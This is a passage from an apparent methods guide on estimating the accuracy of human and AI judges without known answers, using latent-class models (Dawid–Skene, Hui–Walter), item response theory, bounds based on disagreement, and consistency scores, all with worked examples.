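For the random judges, the covariance is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, as it should be. But s is usually unknown, and without it the assessor can learn from the covariances only how large one judge's J is relative to another's. To estimate s and each judge's sensitivity and specificity, the assessor needs to know how often every combination of verdicts occurs, not just how often pairs of judges agree.

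### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard model for this purpose comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates each observer's error rates in patient records when the true entries are unknown. In its example, five anaesthetists used a standard form to grade 45 patients' pre-surgery health on a four-point scale. One of them graded every form three times, several weeks apart.

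The model assumes that each item i belongs to one true class, zᵢ, and that a share πₖ of all items belongs to class k. Each judge j has a confusion matrix. Its entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the judge answers l when the true class is k. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the matrix contains the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Report is sound | Sensitivity | 1 − sensitivity |
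| Report is flawed | 1 − specificity | Specificity |

If yᵢⱼ is judge j's answer on item i, conditional independence means that the probability of all the answers on an item of class k is the product of the judges' entries θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ). The class is unknown, so the likelihood adds up the possibilities for each item and then multiplies across items:

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

The assessor looks for the shares and confusion matrices that maximise L. The assessor could count each judge's errors if the true classes were known, and could use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probable classes if the error rates were known. Neither is known, so the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a rough guess and alternates between the two calculations.

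The E-step estimates the classes from the current error rates:

P(zᵢ = k) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ)

The M-step estimates the shares and the error rates from the current class probabilities:

πₖ = average of P(zᵢ = k) over all items

θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of P(zᵢ = k) over items that judge j labelled l) / (sum of P(zᵢ = k) over all items)

Suppose three judges give verdicts on ten reports. The share of judges who passed a report is a reasonable starting guess for the probability that it is sound.

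| Verdicts of Judges 1, 2 and 3 | Reports | Starting probability of being sound | Probability after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass, pass | 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Pass, pass, fail | 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Pass, fail, fail | 1 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Fail, fail, pass | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Fail, fail, fail | 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The starting probabilities add up to 6, so the M-step estimates that 60% of the reports are sound. The seven reports that Judge 1 passed have probabilities that add up to 5.67, which gives Judge 1 a sensitivity of 5.67 / 6, or 94%. The three that Judge 1 failed contain an expected 2.67 of the 4 flawed reports, which gives a specificity of 67%. The same calculation gives a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 83% for Judge 2, and 72% and 83% for Judge 3.

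The E-step then updates the reports. For the one with the verdicts pass, fail, fail, the calculation is

sound: 0.6 × 0.944 × 0.111 × 0.278 = 0.017

flawed: 0.4 × 0.333 × 0.833 × 0.833 = 0.093

The new probability is 0.017 / (0.017 + 0.093), or 0.16. The report with the verdicts fail, fail, pass also has one pass out of three, but its probability drops further, to 0.07. Judge 1 seldom fails a sound report, so a fail from Judge 1 is strong evidence of a flaw.

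Each iteration raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". It can still stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so assessors often run it from several starting points. In this example, Judge 2's estimated sensitivity and specificity both settle at 100% because the other two judges never outvoted Judge 2, but ten reports are too few to conclude that Judge 2 makes no errors.

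Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original paper. Their software adds prior information to prevent this. By default, this is roughly equivalent to starting each row of a confusion matrix with eight earlier verdicts, 60% of them correct. If the assessor knew which six reports were sound, Judge 2's estimated sensitivity would be (6 + 4.8) / (6 + 8), or 77%, instead of 100%. The prior also favours the solution in which judges do better than chance over the mirror-image solution in which they do worse. But with so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

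Longer rating scales need much more data. On a four-point scale, each judge's matrix has 12 free entries, which is a lot to estimate from 45 patients. Pullin and colleagues describe two simplifications. One gives each judge a single accuracy for each true class and treats all wrong answers as equally likely, leaving four numbers per judge. The other pulls each judge's estimates towards the panel average, so that the estimates for judges with few ratings also draw on the other judges' ratings.

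The model treats the latent class as the truth, which needs care when the class is a grade of health, as in the anaesthetists' example. Such a grade is partly a convention, and no laboratory test could have settled it. Pullin and colleagues aim to recover the true class only as far as it is "meaningful and well-defined". From the data, the model can only divide the patients into four groups within which the anaesthetists' remaining disagreements look independent.

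### Diagnostic tests in two populations

Medical researchers often have only two imperfect tests to compare. The epidemiologists Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. Researchers commonly treat the older test as correct, which counts its mistakes against the newer one. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives the example of computer diagnosis, which looks worse than it is when researchers score it against a doctor's diagnosis.

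Hui and Walter solve this by applying both tests in two populations with different rates of disease. They assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests' errors are conditionally independent. A second population adds three independent frequencies to the data but only one new unknown, its rate of disease. The table applies the same count to judges who give pass-or-fail verdicts.

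| Judges and batches of reports | Independent frequencies | Unknown quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one batch | 3 | 5 |
| Two judges, two batches | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one batch | 7 | 7 |
| Five judges, one batch | 31 | 11 |

Enough frequencies are necessary but not sufficient. With two judges, the method fails if both batches contain the same share of sound reports. With three judges and one batch, it fails if any judge's verdicts are unrelated to the true classes. A mirror solution also remains. Hui and Walter remove it by requiring the standard test to have a positive J.

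Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

The model's estimated disease rates are 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. Nearly everyone in the school district was healthy, so most of the nine people there who tested positive only on the Tine test were false positives. Nine people is about 1.7% of the healthy population there, close to the model's estimated false-positive rate of 1.6% for Tine. Most of the evidence about missed cases comes from the sanatorium. The estimated false-negative rates are 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine.

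Hui and Walter could compare these last two figures with an earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture. In that study, Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine missed 3.3%, so the estimates were good. But all of those patients had tuberculosis, so the comparison can't check the estimates of false positives. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine both look for a skin reaction to tuberculin. A person who was once infected but never became ill can react to both. The latent class may therefore be closer to people who react to tuberculin than to people who have tuberculosis.

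The research institute could use this method with one expert and one AI judge if it had two batches of reports, perhaps from an older and a newer AI agent. It would have to assume that each judge has the same error rates on both batches, which is doubtful. If the newer agent makes fewer but subtler errors, both judges will have lower specificity on its reports.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists face the same problem when they study a community from outside. They don't know the right answers to their questions or which informants are knowledgeable. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a model that estimates both.

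In this model, an informant knows the answer to a question with probability D, called cultural competence, and otherwise guesses at random among L options:

P(correct) = D + (1 − D)/L

An informant with a competence of 0.7 will get 0.7 + 0.3/5, or 76%, of five-option questions right. For yes-or-no questions, D equals c, which is twice the accuracy minus one, and the agreement formula is the same as for the three judges.

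The theory assumes that one set of correct answers applies to all informants, that their answers are conditionally independent, and that each informant's competence is the same on every question. Under these assumptions, yes-or-no answers from three informants with some knowledge are enough to estimate competence. More informants make it possible to test the assumptions. Five informants form ten pairs, which give ten products of competences but only five unknowns. If a single set of answers explains the data, one factor should account for most of the pattern in those products. Two groups with different beliefs would produce a second large factor or negative correlations between informants, and Romney and colleagues say the model doesn't apply in that case.

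Batchelder and Romney show that the version with separate hit and false-alarm rates has the same structure as an older statistical model with two latent classes of people. The roles of people and questions are swapped, so that the classes are the questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no". They also derive the best way to combine answers when informants have no bias towards "yes" or "no" and each set of answers is equally likely beforehand. Each informant's vote gets the weight

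ln[(1 + D) / (1 − D)]

For accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker judges have a combined weight of 2.23, so together they narrowly outvote the strongest.

Romney and colleagues explicitly define a correct answer as the culture's shared answer. They discuss a study by the anthropologist James Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the variety of each manioc plant. Informants who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when Boster repeated the test, and he inferred that they knew more. That inference is safe for plant names, because a plant's local name is whatever the community calls it, but it would not be safe for whether the plant is poisonous.

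The theory therefore suits indeterminate questions where the institute wants to measure consensus, such as how important senior researchers consider a finding, but not the question of whether a report's conclusion follows from its data.

### Question difficulty and item response theory

The basic Dawid–Skene and consensus models assume that a judge is equally likely to be right about every question of the same class. Suppose instead that half the reports are easy and every judge gets them right, while the other half are hard and each judge is right 60% of the time. Each judge is then 80% accurate overall. Any two judges agree on all the easy reports and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% in total. From this agreement rate, the three-judge formula gives an estimated accuracy of 86%. The estimate is too high because errors cluster on the hard reports, which makes the judges agree more often than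 independent judges of the same accuracy would.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, includes difficulty directly. A common version gives each test taker an ability θ, and gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A test taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. If the ability is one unit above the difficulty and a is 1, the chance is 73%. Some versions add a guessing parameter, which keeps the probability from approaching zero.

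Examiners normally fit these models to answers already marked right or wrong, as Assfalg and Erdfelder (2012) note. Without an answer key, the model has to estimate the key as well. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, do this by adding difficulty, discrimination and guessing to the Dawid–Skene model. They describe its output as "consensus categories", a more modest claim than calling them true classes. Later consensus models from anthropology also estimate the difficulty of each question (Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder, 2014, *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes*).

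These models need additional conventions before their parameters have definite values. Adding one to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, so the assessor has to fix a zero point and a unit, usually by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mirror solution still remains. Each new report also adds a difficulty parameter, and five verdicts provide little information about it, because a split panel could mean either a hard report or weak judges. The assessor has to supply the missing information through priors or shared parameters.

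The recent models for AI judges apply item response theory in another way. The report corresponds to the test taker, its quality to the test taker's ability, and the judge to the exam question. A judge with high discrimination gives clearly different ratings to good and bad reports.

### AGORA and ordered ratings

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses this arrangement to combine the ratings of several language models. For each judge and each dimension of quality, such as coherence or relevance, AGORA estimates a discrimination α and a set of increasing thresholds β:

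P(rating is at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − βₖ)))

Suppose two judges have discriminations (α) of 2 and 0.2, and both have a threshold of 1 for giving at least 4 out of 5. Each has a 27% chance of giving that rating to a report of average quality (θ = 0). For a better report (θ = 1), the chance rises to 73% for the first judge but only 31% for the second. A judge's influence on the estimated quality is roughly proportional to α², so if all their thresholds are the same, the first judge has 100 times as much influence on the estimate for an average report. The thresholds separately account for how lenient or strict each judge is.

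AGORA differs from Dawid–Skene mainly by using the order of the ratings. On a five-point scale, a Dawid–Skene matrix has 20 free entries per judge and treats 4 and 5 as no more alike than 1 and 5. AGORA needs five parameters per judge, one discrimination and four thresholds. Ahn proves that on scales of three to ten points, Dawid–Skene generally needs more items than AGORA to reach the same accuracy, provided that quality takes a few discrete levels and both models are correct. This advantage disappears for pass-or-fail verdicts, where both models have two parameters per judge.

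AGORA also estimates the correlations between dimensions. If coherent summaries tend to be relevant, ratings of coherence provide some evidence about relevance, which helps when there are few items. The fitting procedure, another form of EM, estimates a distribution for each item's quality, re-estimates each judge's discrimination and thresholds, updates the correlations, and repeats. A penalty keeps a very consistent judge's discrimination from growing without limit, much as a prior keeps Dawid–Skene probabilities away from 0 and 1.

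The gain from weighting judges instead of taking a plain average depends on how much the judges differ. In a simplified version of the model, Ahn considers five judges whose ratings correlate with the latent quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best possible weights produce a score whose squared correlation with quality is 0.79, against 0.74 for the plain average. Estimated weights do worse than the best possible ones, and in simulations they beat the average 47% of the time with 25 items and 96% of the time with 100. With a few dozen items and judges this similar, an assessor loses little by using the average.

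Three informative judges are enough to identify the simplified model, except for the direction of the quality scale. AGORA requires every discrimination to be positive, and its software reverses the scale if the estimated quality is negatively correlated with the average rating. The assessor therefore assumes that the panel's average rating is positively correlated with true quality. Because discriminations must be positive, AGORA can only ignore a judge who is reliably wrong, whereas Dawid–Skene can learn to reverse that judge's verdicts.

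Ahn calls the latent variable quality but acknowledges that the result inherits any bias all the judges share. If all five judges prefer long summaries, length becomes part of what AGORA measures. Other statistical models from 2026 try to represent the dependence between judges directly.

### One AI judge under several prompts

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) fits the same kind of model to a single AI judge. The judge rates every item with its original instructions and with three slightly altered versions, which contain typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each version counts as a separate judge with its own discrimination and thresholds, while the item's latent quality stays the same across versions.

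Choi and colleagues first check whether the ratings are stable. One of their two measures is marginal reliability, which compares the spread of the estimated qualities with the uncertainty about each of them:

reliability = variance of estimates / (variance of estimates + average uncertainty)

They accept values above 0.7 and interpret 0.7 as meaning that 70% of the variance reflects true differences in quality. That interpretation is too generous because all four sets of ratings come from one model. The latent quantity is therefore that model's consistent rating tendency, rather than true quality or even the consensus of a panel.

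Choi and colleagues then compare the judges that pass this stage with human raters. They compare the ranges of the two sets of estimated qualities and measure how far apart the two distributions are. Neither measure compares the ratings item by item, so a judge that ranked the items in exactly the opposite order from the humans could have the same distribution of qualities and appear perfectly aligned. An assessor should also check the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

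### A model of individual verdicts

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, ask how far to trust a panel's majority vote on one particular item. Their judges choose between two answers, A and B. The data are the probabilities that each language model assigns to its possible verdicts, so the model can use more information than the final choices. It describes the log-odds that judge j prefers A on item i under condition c as

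aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ꜀ + κⱼ꜀ + random error

Here qᵢ is the panel's underlying preference for A, aⱼ is how strongly the judge responds to it, and bⱼ is the judge's general lean towards A. The conditions are deliberate changes, such as showing the answers in the opposite order. δ꜀ is the effect of a change on the whole panel, and κⱼ꜀ is the extra effect on one judge. If q = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the judge gives A a probability of 82%. If swapping the order lowers the log-odds by 1, the probability falls to 62%, although the answers are the same.

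Ba and colleagues predict each judge's verdict from the other judges' responses and derive three warning signs. The panel as a whole may have no clear preference, individual judges may be unsure or contradict the predictions, and the verdicts may shift when the conditions change. The model converts each sign into a percentile by comparing it with other unlabelled items and then combines the percentiles:

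risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

An item at the 90th percentile on one sign and the 50th on the other two gets a risk score of 0.71. An assessor can use these scores to rank items and decide which to send for human review, but a score of 0.71 does not mean that the verdict has a 71% chance of being wrong.

Ba and colleagues state that q is the panel's consensus preference and not "a correctness oracle". They also acknowledge that their measure of uncertainty can stay low when all the judges confidently make the same mistake. The other signs can detect some of these cases, for example when swapping the order of the answers changes a unanimous verdict. The model cannot detect a shared mistake that persists under every change of conditions.

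### When the latent quantity is the truth

All of these models explain the judges' agreement by a hidden quantity, and the assessor decides what to call it. Suppose three judges pass long reports and fail short ones, correctly telling long from short 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. Pairs of these judges will agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the reports, the same rates as if the three had been telling sound reports from unsound ones with 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy.

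If 60% of the long reports are sound and 60% of the short ones are flawed, the best judge's accuracy on soundness is only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. The other two have accuracies of 56% and 54%. The judges still beat chance, and the model fits the data perfectly. No test of fit would detect the problem, because the judges' verdicts are conditionally independent given length, though not given soundness, which is what the assessor cares about.

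The estimates can be read as accuracies only if there is independent reason to think that the judges agree because they are responding to whether the reports are sound. A few known answers can provide that reason. Suppose the institute replicates 20 randomly chosen reports. A judge who is 90% accurate has only about a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer right, while a judge who is 58% accurate has about a 91% chance.

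## What agreement can show when judges share errors

Latent-variable models treat agreement between judges as evidence of competence, so shared errors make judges appear more competent than they are. Two AI judges may share errors because they are versions of the same model or learned from the same data. In the extreme case, the two judges are exact copies and agree even when they are wrong.

### Two copies and a better judge

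Suppose half of the institute's reports are sound. The first two judges are the same language model under two names. They always give the same verdict, and they judge 70% of the reports correctly. The third judge is a human expert who judges 90% correctly and whose errors are independent of theirs.

The copies agree with each other on every report, and each agrees with the expert on 66% of reports (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). An assessor who assumes conditional independence and applies the three-judge formula gets c₁c₂ = 1 and c₁c₃ = c₂c₃ = 0.32, so c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.32.

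| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy | 70% | 100% |
| Expert | 90% | 66% |

The model takes the copies' verdicts as the truth, so its estimate of the expert's accuracy is just how often the expert agrees with them. The expert disagrees with the copies on 34 of every 100 reports. Under the model, the expert is certainly wrong about all 34, but the expert is actually right about 27 of them.

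This can happen even when the judges aren't exact copies. Two independent judges with 70% accuracy would both be wrong on 9% of reports. If they are instead both wrong on 13%, they agree with each other as often as with the expert, and the formula gives all three judges an accuracy of 78%. If they are both wrong on 20%, the formula gives the two judges 89% and the expert 71%.

Collecting more reports makes the agreement rates more precise, which only makes the assessor more confident in the wrong figures. The same verdicts would also appear if the copies were perfect and the expert 66% accurate, or the reverse. Statisticians call such accuracies non-identifiable, because different values predict exactly the same data.

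### Warnings from diagnostic testing

Medical statisticians have found the same problem in real data. In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) examined three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known. They fitted the independence model without using the true status, then compared its estimates with the correct figures.

| | Model's estimate | True value |
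|---|---|---|
| Share with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
| Specificity of the three tests | 87%, 87%, 69% | 60%, 64%, 46% |

The tests shared errors, so the model overestimated the accuracy of all three. For the 207 people who tested positive on every test, it estimated a 99% chance of impaired hearing, but only 63% of them had it. For the 162 who tested negative on every test, it estimated a chance under 1%, but 23% of them had impaired hearing.

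The results of the three tests could not have shown this, because the independence model for three tests has as many unknowns as frequencies to fit.

Adding a fourth judge can show that the assumption of conditional independence is wrong without showing how the judges' errors are related. Suppose the institute adds a second expert, who is 80% accurate and makes independent errors. No set of four accuracies now fits the verdicts under conditional independence, but two explanations that drop the assumption fit them perfectly.

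| | If the copies share errors | If the experts share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy | 70% | 100% |
| First expert | 90% | 66% |
| Second expert | 80% | 62% |

Both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of verdicts. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that the problem is general. A model that assumes the wrong kind of dependence can give biased estimates of error rates, and with few tests, comparing model fit may not identify the right model. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

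A model that allows for dependence between every pair of judges can have too many unknowns for the data. Four judges give 15 independent frequencies. The independence model already has nine unknowns, and a dependence term for each of the six pairs in each of the two true classes brings the total to 21. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) notes that such extensions can leave too little information for a unique estimate.

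Pepe and Janes concluded in their working paper that nobody could endorse the results of latent class analysis as scientific. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), makes the milder recommendation that researchers justify their assumptions about dependence from a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. The simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* confirm that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but they also support using the independence model when the alternative is to treat one imperfect test as the truth, which did much worse.

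### Restoring identification

The institute can settle some of these cases by using what it knows about the judges. For example, if it knows that two judges run on the same model, it can count them as one.

A second batch with a different share of sound reports also helps. Between batches, a judge's pass rate changes by the difference in that share multiplied by the judge's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), however the judges' errors are related. Suppose 80% of the reports in the second batch are sound, compared with 50% in the first. The copies' pass rate rises from 50% to 62%, and the first expert's from 50% to 74%. The expert's J is therefore twice that of the copies, which contradicts the estimates from the independence model. This comparison assumes, as Hui and Walter do, that each judge has the same error rates in both batches.

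The most direct remedy is to check some answers. According to a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) summary of a follow-up paper by Albert and Dodd, when researchers knew the true status of even a small percentage of cases, the estimated error rates barely depended on how the judges' errors were assumed to be related.

In the example with the copies, the institute could replicate 20 randomly chosen reports on which the copies and the first expert disagree. The independence model predicts that the copies will be right about all 20, so a single result in the expert's favour would refute it. In fact, the expert would be right in roughly 16 cases. This sample would show who is better, but to learn how accurate each judge is, the institute must also check some reports on which they agree. In this example, the copies and the expert are all wrong on about 5% of those.

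### What disagreement proves without independence

Because every disagreement on a yes-or-no question means one error, two judges' error rates e₁ and e₂ satisfy

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2w

where d is the share of questions on which they disagree and w is the share on which both are wrong. If they disagree on 30% of questions, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one judge is wrong on 15% or more. Shared errors can only increase the total.

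The two error rates also cannot differ by more than d. If the institute has established that one judge is 90% accurate on these questions, another judge who disagrees with the first on 30% of them must be between 60% and 80% accurate. Neither result requires any assumption about how the judges' errors are related.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, use similar reasoning to test whether every judge on a panel can meet a chosen standard. Suppose the institute requires sensitivity and specificity to both be at least 80%. One judge passes 70 of 100 reports and another passes 45. The first can meet the standard only if at least 63 reports are sound, because with fewer, 70 passes would include too many flawed reports. The second can meet it only if at most 56 are sound, because with more, 45 passes would miss too many sound ones.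 No number of sound reports satisfies both conditions, so at least one judge falls below the standard.

The alarm tries every possible number of sound reports and goes off if none would allow every judge to meet the standard. For two judges and a standard t, this happens when their pass rates differ by more than 1 − t. For an 80% standard, that is a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

Outside information makes the alarm more sensitive. If the institute knows that between 40% and 60% of the reports are sound, even a single judge who passes more than 68% of them cannot meet the 80% standard.

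### Linear-programming alarms

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the method to questions with more than two possible answers. For each judge, the unknowns are the numbers of items from each true class that received each label. These counts must be whole numbers that add up to both the judge's label totals and the class totals in an assumed answer key. The required accuracy adds further inequalities. Linear programming can then check whether any counts satisfy all these constraints. The assessor repeats the check for every possible set of class totals, of which there are 351 for 25 items and three labels.

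In principle the alarm has no false positives. If every judge met the standard, the true numbers would satisfy all the constraints, and the search would find at least one solution. An alarm therefore proves that at least one judge falls short, but not which one. This proof holds only if the questions have correct answers. On indeterminate questions, an alarm may mean only that no single answer key exists.

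The guarantee also depends on a correct calculation. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, applies the method to two graders who compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a language model benchmark. One grader preferred the first answer 4 times, preferred the second 18 times and declared 3 ties. The other's totals were 5, 10 and 10. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these totals prove at least one grader is less than 50% accurate on at least one label.

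We cannot tell from the graders' totals alone that either grader fell below 50% on any label. If the correct totals for the three labels are 6, 15 and 4, the first grader could have labelled 4, 15 and 3 of these items correctly, and the second 5, 10 and 4. Both would then be right on at least two-thirds of the items with each label. When compared with human majority votes, however, both graders did fall below 50% on some label.

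An alarm based on totals misses many errors. Two judges who each pass 50 of 100 reports will never trigger it, even if they pass opposite halves. Comparing their verdicts report by report would expose the conflict, but no comparison of verdicts can expose an error that every judge makes. If the whole panel passes the same flawed reports, its verdicts perfectly fit an answer key that marks those reports as sound. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues therefore recommend panels large enough that a few members are more likely to fail than all of them at once, which adding copies of the same judge would not achieve.

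### Bounds for panels of language models

Disagreement puts an upper limit on the judges' combined accuracy, but without further assumptions, their verdicts put no lower limit on it. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a related result about the share of items that truly belong to a class, such as the share of comments that are toxic. If the judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, every share from 0% to 100% is consistent with any set of verdicts.

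The proof considers verdicts that are unrelated to the truth, so that each combination of verdicts is as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. The observed frequencies are then the same whatever share of comments is toxic. Adding models or prompts doesn't rule out this case. Assuming that toxic comments receive at least as many "toxic" verdicts as harmless comments do doesn't rule it out either, because the numbers could still be equal. Chen and colleagues also show that any method that always reports an interval, with 95% confidence intervals that are valid in all these cases, must return the full range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

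Known answers can narrow the range. If a judge's sensitivity is at least a, its specificity is at least b, and it labels a share m of items toxic, then the true share θ satisfies

(m + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ m / a

The upper limit holds because the judge labels at least aθ of all items toxic. The lower limit follows from the same argument applied to harmless items.

Chen and colleagues tested these bounds on 1,000 items labelled by three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. Experts had established that 65.0% were toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% toxic, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%, which put the bounds at 49.7% and 70.7%. Adding the other two models did not narrow the bounds. Allowing for sampling error in the sensitivities and specificities widened the range to 46.8–74.4%.

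The Rogan–Gladen correction would give a single estimate of 65.0% from the same GPT-4 figures. It treats the sensitivity and specificity as exact, whereas Chen and colleagues treat them as minimums. Their range is less precise, but it stays valid if the judge does better on the target questions than on the seeds. It can fail if the judge does worse, so their method still assumes that the minimums transfer from the seeds to the target questions.

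Keeping each model's verdicts separate also narrows the range. When Chen and colleagues used only the number of "toxic" votes per item, the range widened from 49.7–70.7% to 34.8–73.1%, because a vote count does not show whether a vote came from GPT-4 or the much less accurate Claude-2.

### Distinctions a judge cannot perceive

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) attributes some shared errors to differences that the judges can't perceive. It describes each judge by a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members look identical to that judge. Any conclusion the judge draws from what it perceives must be the same for every input in a group. If a sound report and a flawed one fall into the same group, the judge gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them.

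Asking the judge how confident it is won't reveal the blind spot, because it will give the same answer for both reports. The judge can learn of the blind spot only from someone who can tell the reports apart. Showing it both reports side by side might reveal a difference, because the pair is a new input that the original partition doesn't cover.

Adding a judge lets a panel distinguish more only if the new judge can tell apart two inputs that no current member can. Suppose one judge notices only statistical errors and another notices only missing control groups. Together they can tell reports with either flaw from sound ones, but both would miss that a report relies on contaminated data, as would ten more judges with the same two abilities.

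The argument restricts language models less than it seems to. Mahran counts a model that can copy its input as able to distinguish any two texts, even if it doesn't understand the difference. The strict limit therefore applies mainly when the judge's input lacks the evidence, for example when two reports are identical but only one laboratory ran the experiment. In other cases a judge may register a difference without knowing that it matters, a failure the partition doesn't describe.

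Seed questions can expose a blind spot only if the assessor knows about the relevant flaw. The institute can plant statistical errors and remove control groups, but it cannot plant a type of error that nobody has recognised. Replicating randomly chosen reports partly avoids this problem, because a failed replication can reveal that a report is wrong before anyone knows why.

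## Scoring judges by consistency, peer comparison and predicted answers

Latent-variable models need several judges, many reports and an assumption about how the judges' errors are related. Other scoring methods require less. An assessor can check whether one judge's answers are consistent with each other, compare each judge with the rest of the panel, or ask judges to predict what the others will answer. Economists designed many of these methods to pay people for honest answers, but a payment that rewards honesty doesn't necessarily show who is competent.

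### Consistency and discrimination

A good judge gives similar answers to similar cases and different answers to cases that really differ. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call these two properties, consistency and discrimination, "silver standards" for use when the truth is unavailable. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau combined them in the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index:

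CWS = variation between different cases / variation between repeats of the same case

Suppose a judge estimates the number of errors in each of three reports twice. The estimates are 4 and 6 for the first report, 9 and 11 for the second, and 14 and 16 for the third. The three averages (5, 10 and 15) have a variance of 25, which the assessor doubles to 50 because each is an average of two estimates. The variance within each pair is 2, so the index is 50 / 2, or 25. A second judge, who gives 4 and 10, 7 and 13, and 10 and 16, has an index of 18 / 18, or 1, which is typical of someone who cannot tell the reports apart.

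This calculation doesn't use the true numbers of errors. If the reports contained 15, 10 and 5 errors, the first judge would have ranked them backwards and would still score 25. A judge who assumed one error for every ten pages would score even higher, because a report's length, and therefore the judge's estimate, never changes. A low index on cases that clearly differ is therefore a bad sign, but a high index shows only that the judge responds consistently to some difference between the cases. The index also rises when the reports are more varied, so an assessor should compare judges only on the same set of reports.

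Human judges may remember their first answer, so assessors hide the repeats among other cases. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates differed by no more than 10 percentage points in 62% of the repeated cases, and by more than 20 points in 13%. A language model can often reproduce its answer to an identical prompt, which makes the denominator tiny even if its judgment is poor. Choi and colleagues used a harder test of consistency, in which they slightly altered the prompt.

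### Coherence

Answers to different questions can also contradict each other. A judge's probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe a measure of incoherence, which is the distance between the judge's answers and the nearest coherent answers:

incoherence = √[Σ (stated probability − nearest coherent probability)²]

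If a judge gives a report a 70% chance of being sound and a 50% chance of being flawed, the nearest coherent answers are 60% and 40%. The incoherence is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14.

A judge whose answers are incoherent could have done better. If the report is sound, correcting the two original answers reduces their total squared error from 0.34 to 0.32. If the report is flawed, the total falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The assessor can therefore tell that the correction helps without knowing whether the report is sound. But coherence is little evidence of competence, because a judge who gives every report a 99% chance of being sound and a 1% chance of being flawed is perfectly coherent and doesn't distinguish sound reports from flawed ones.

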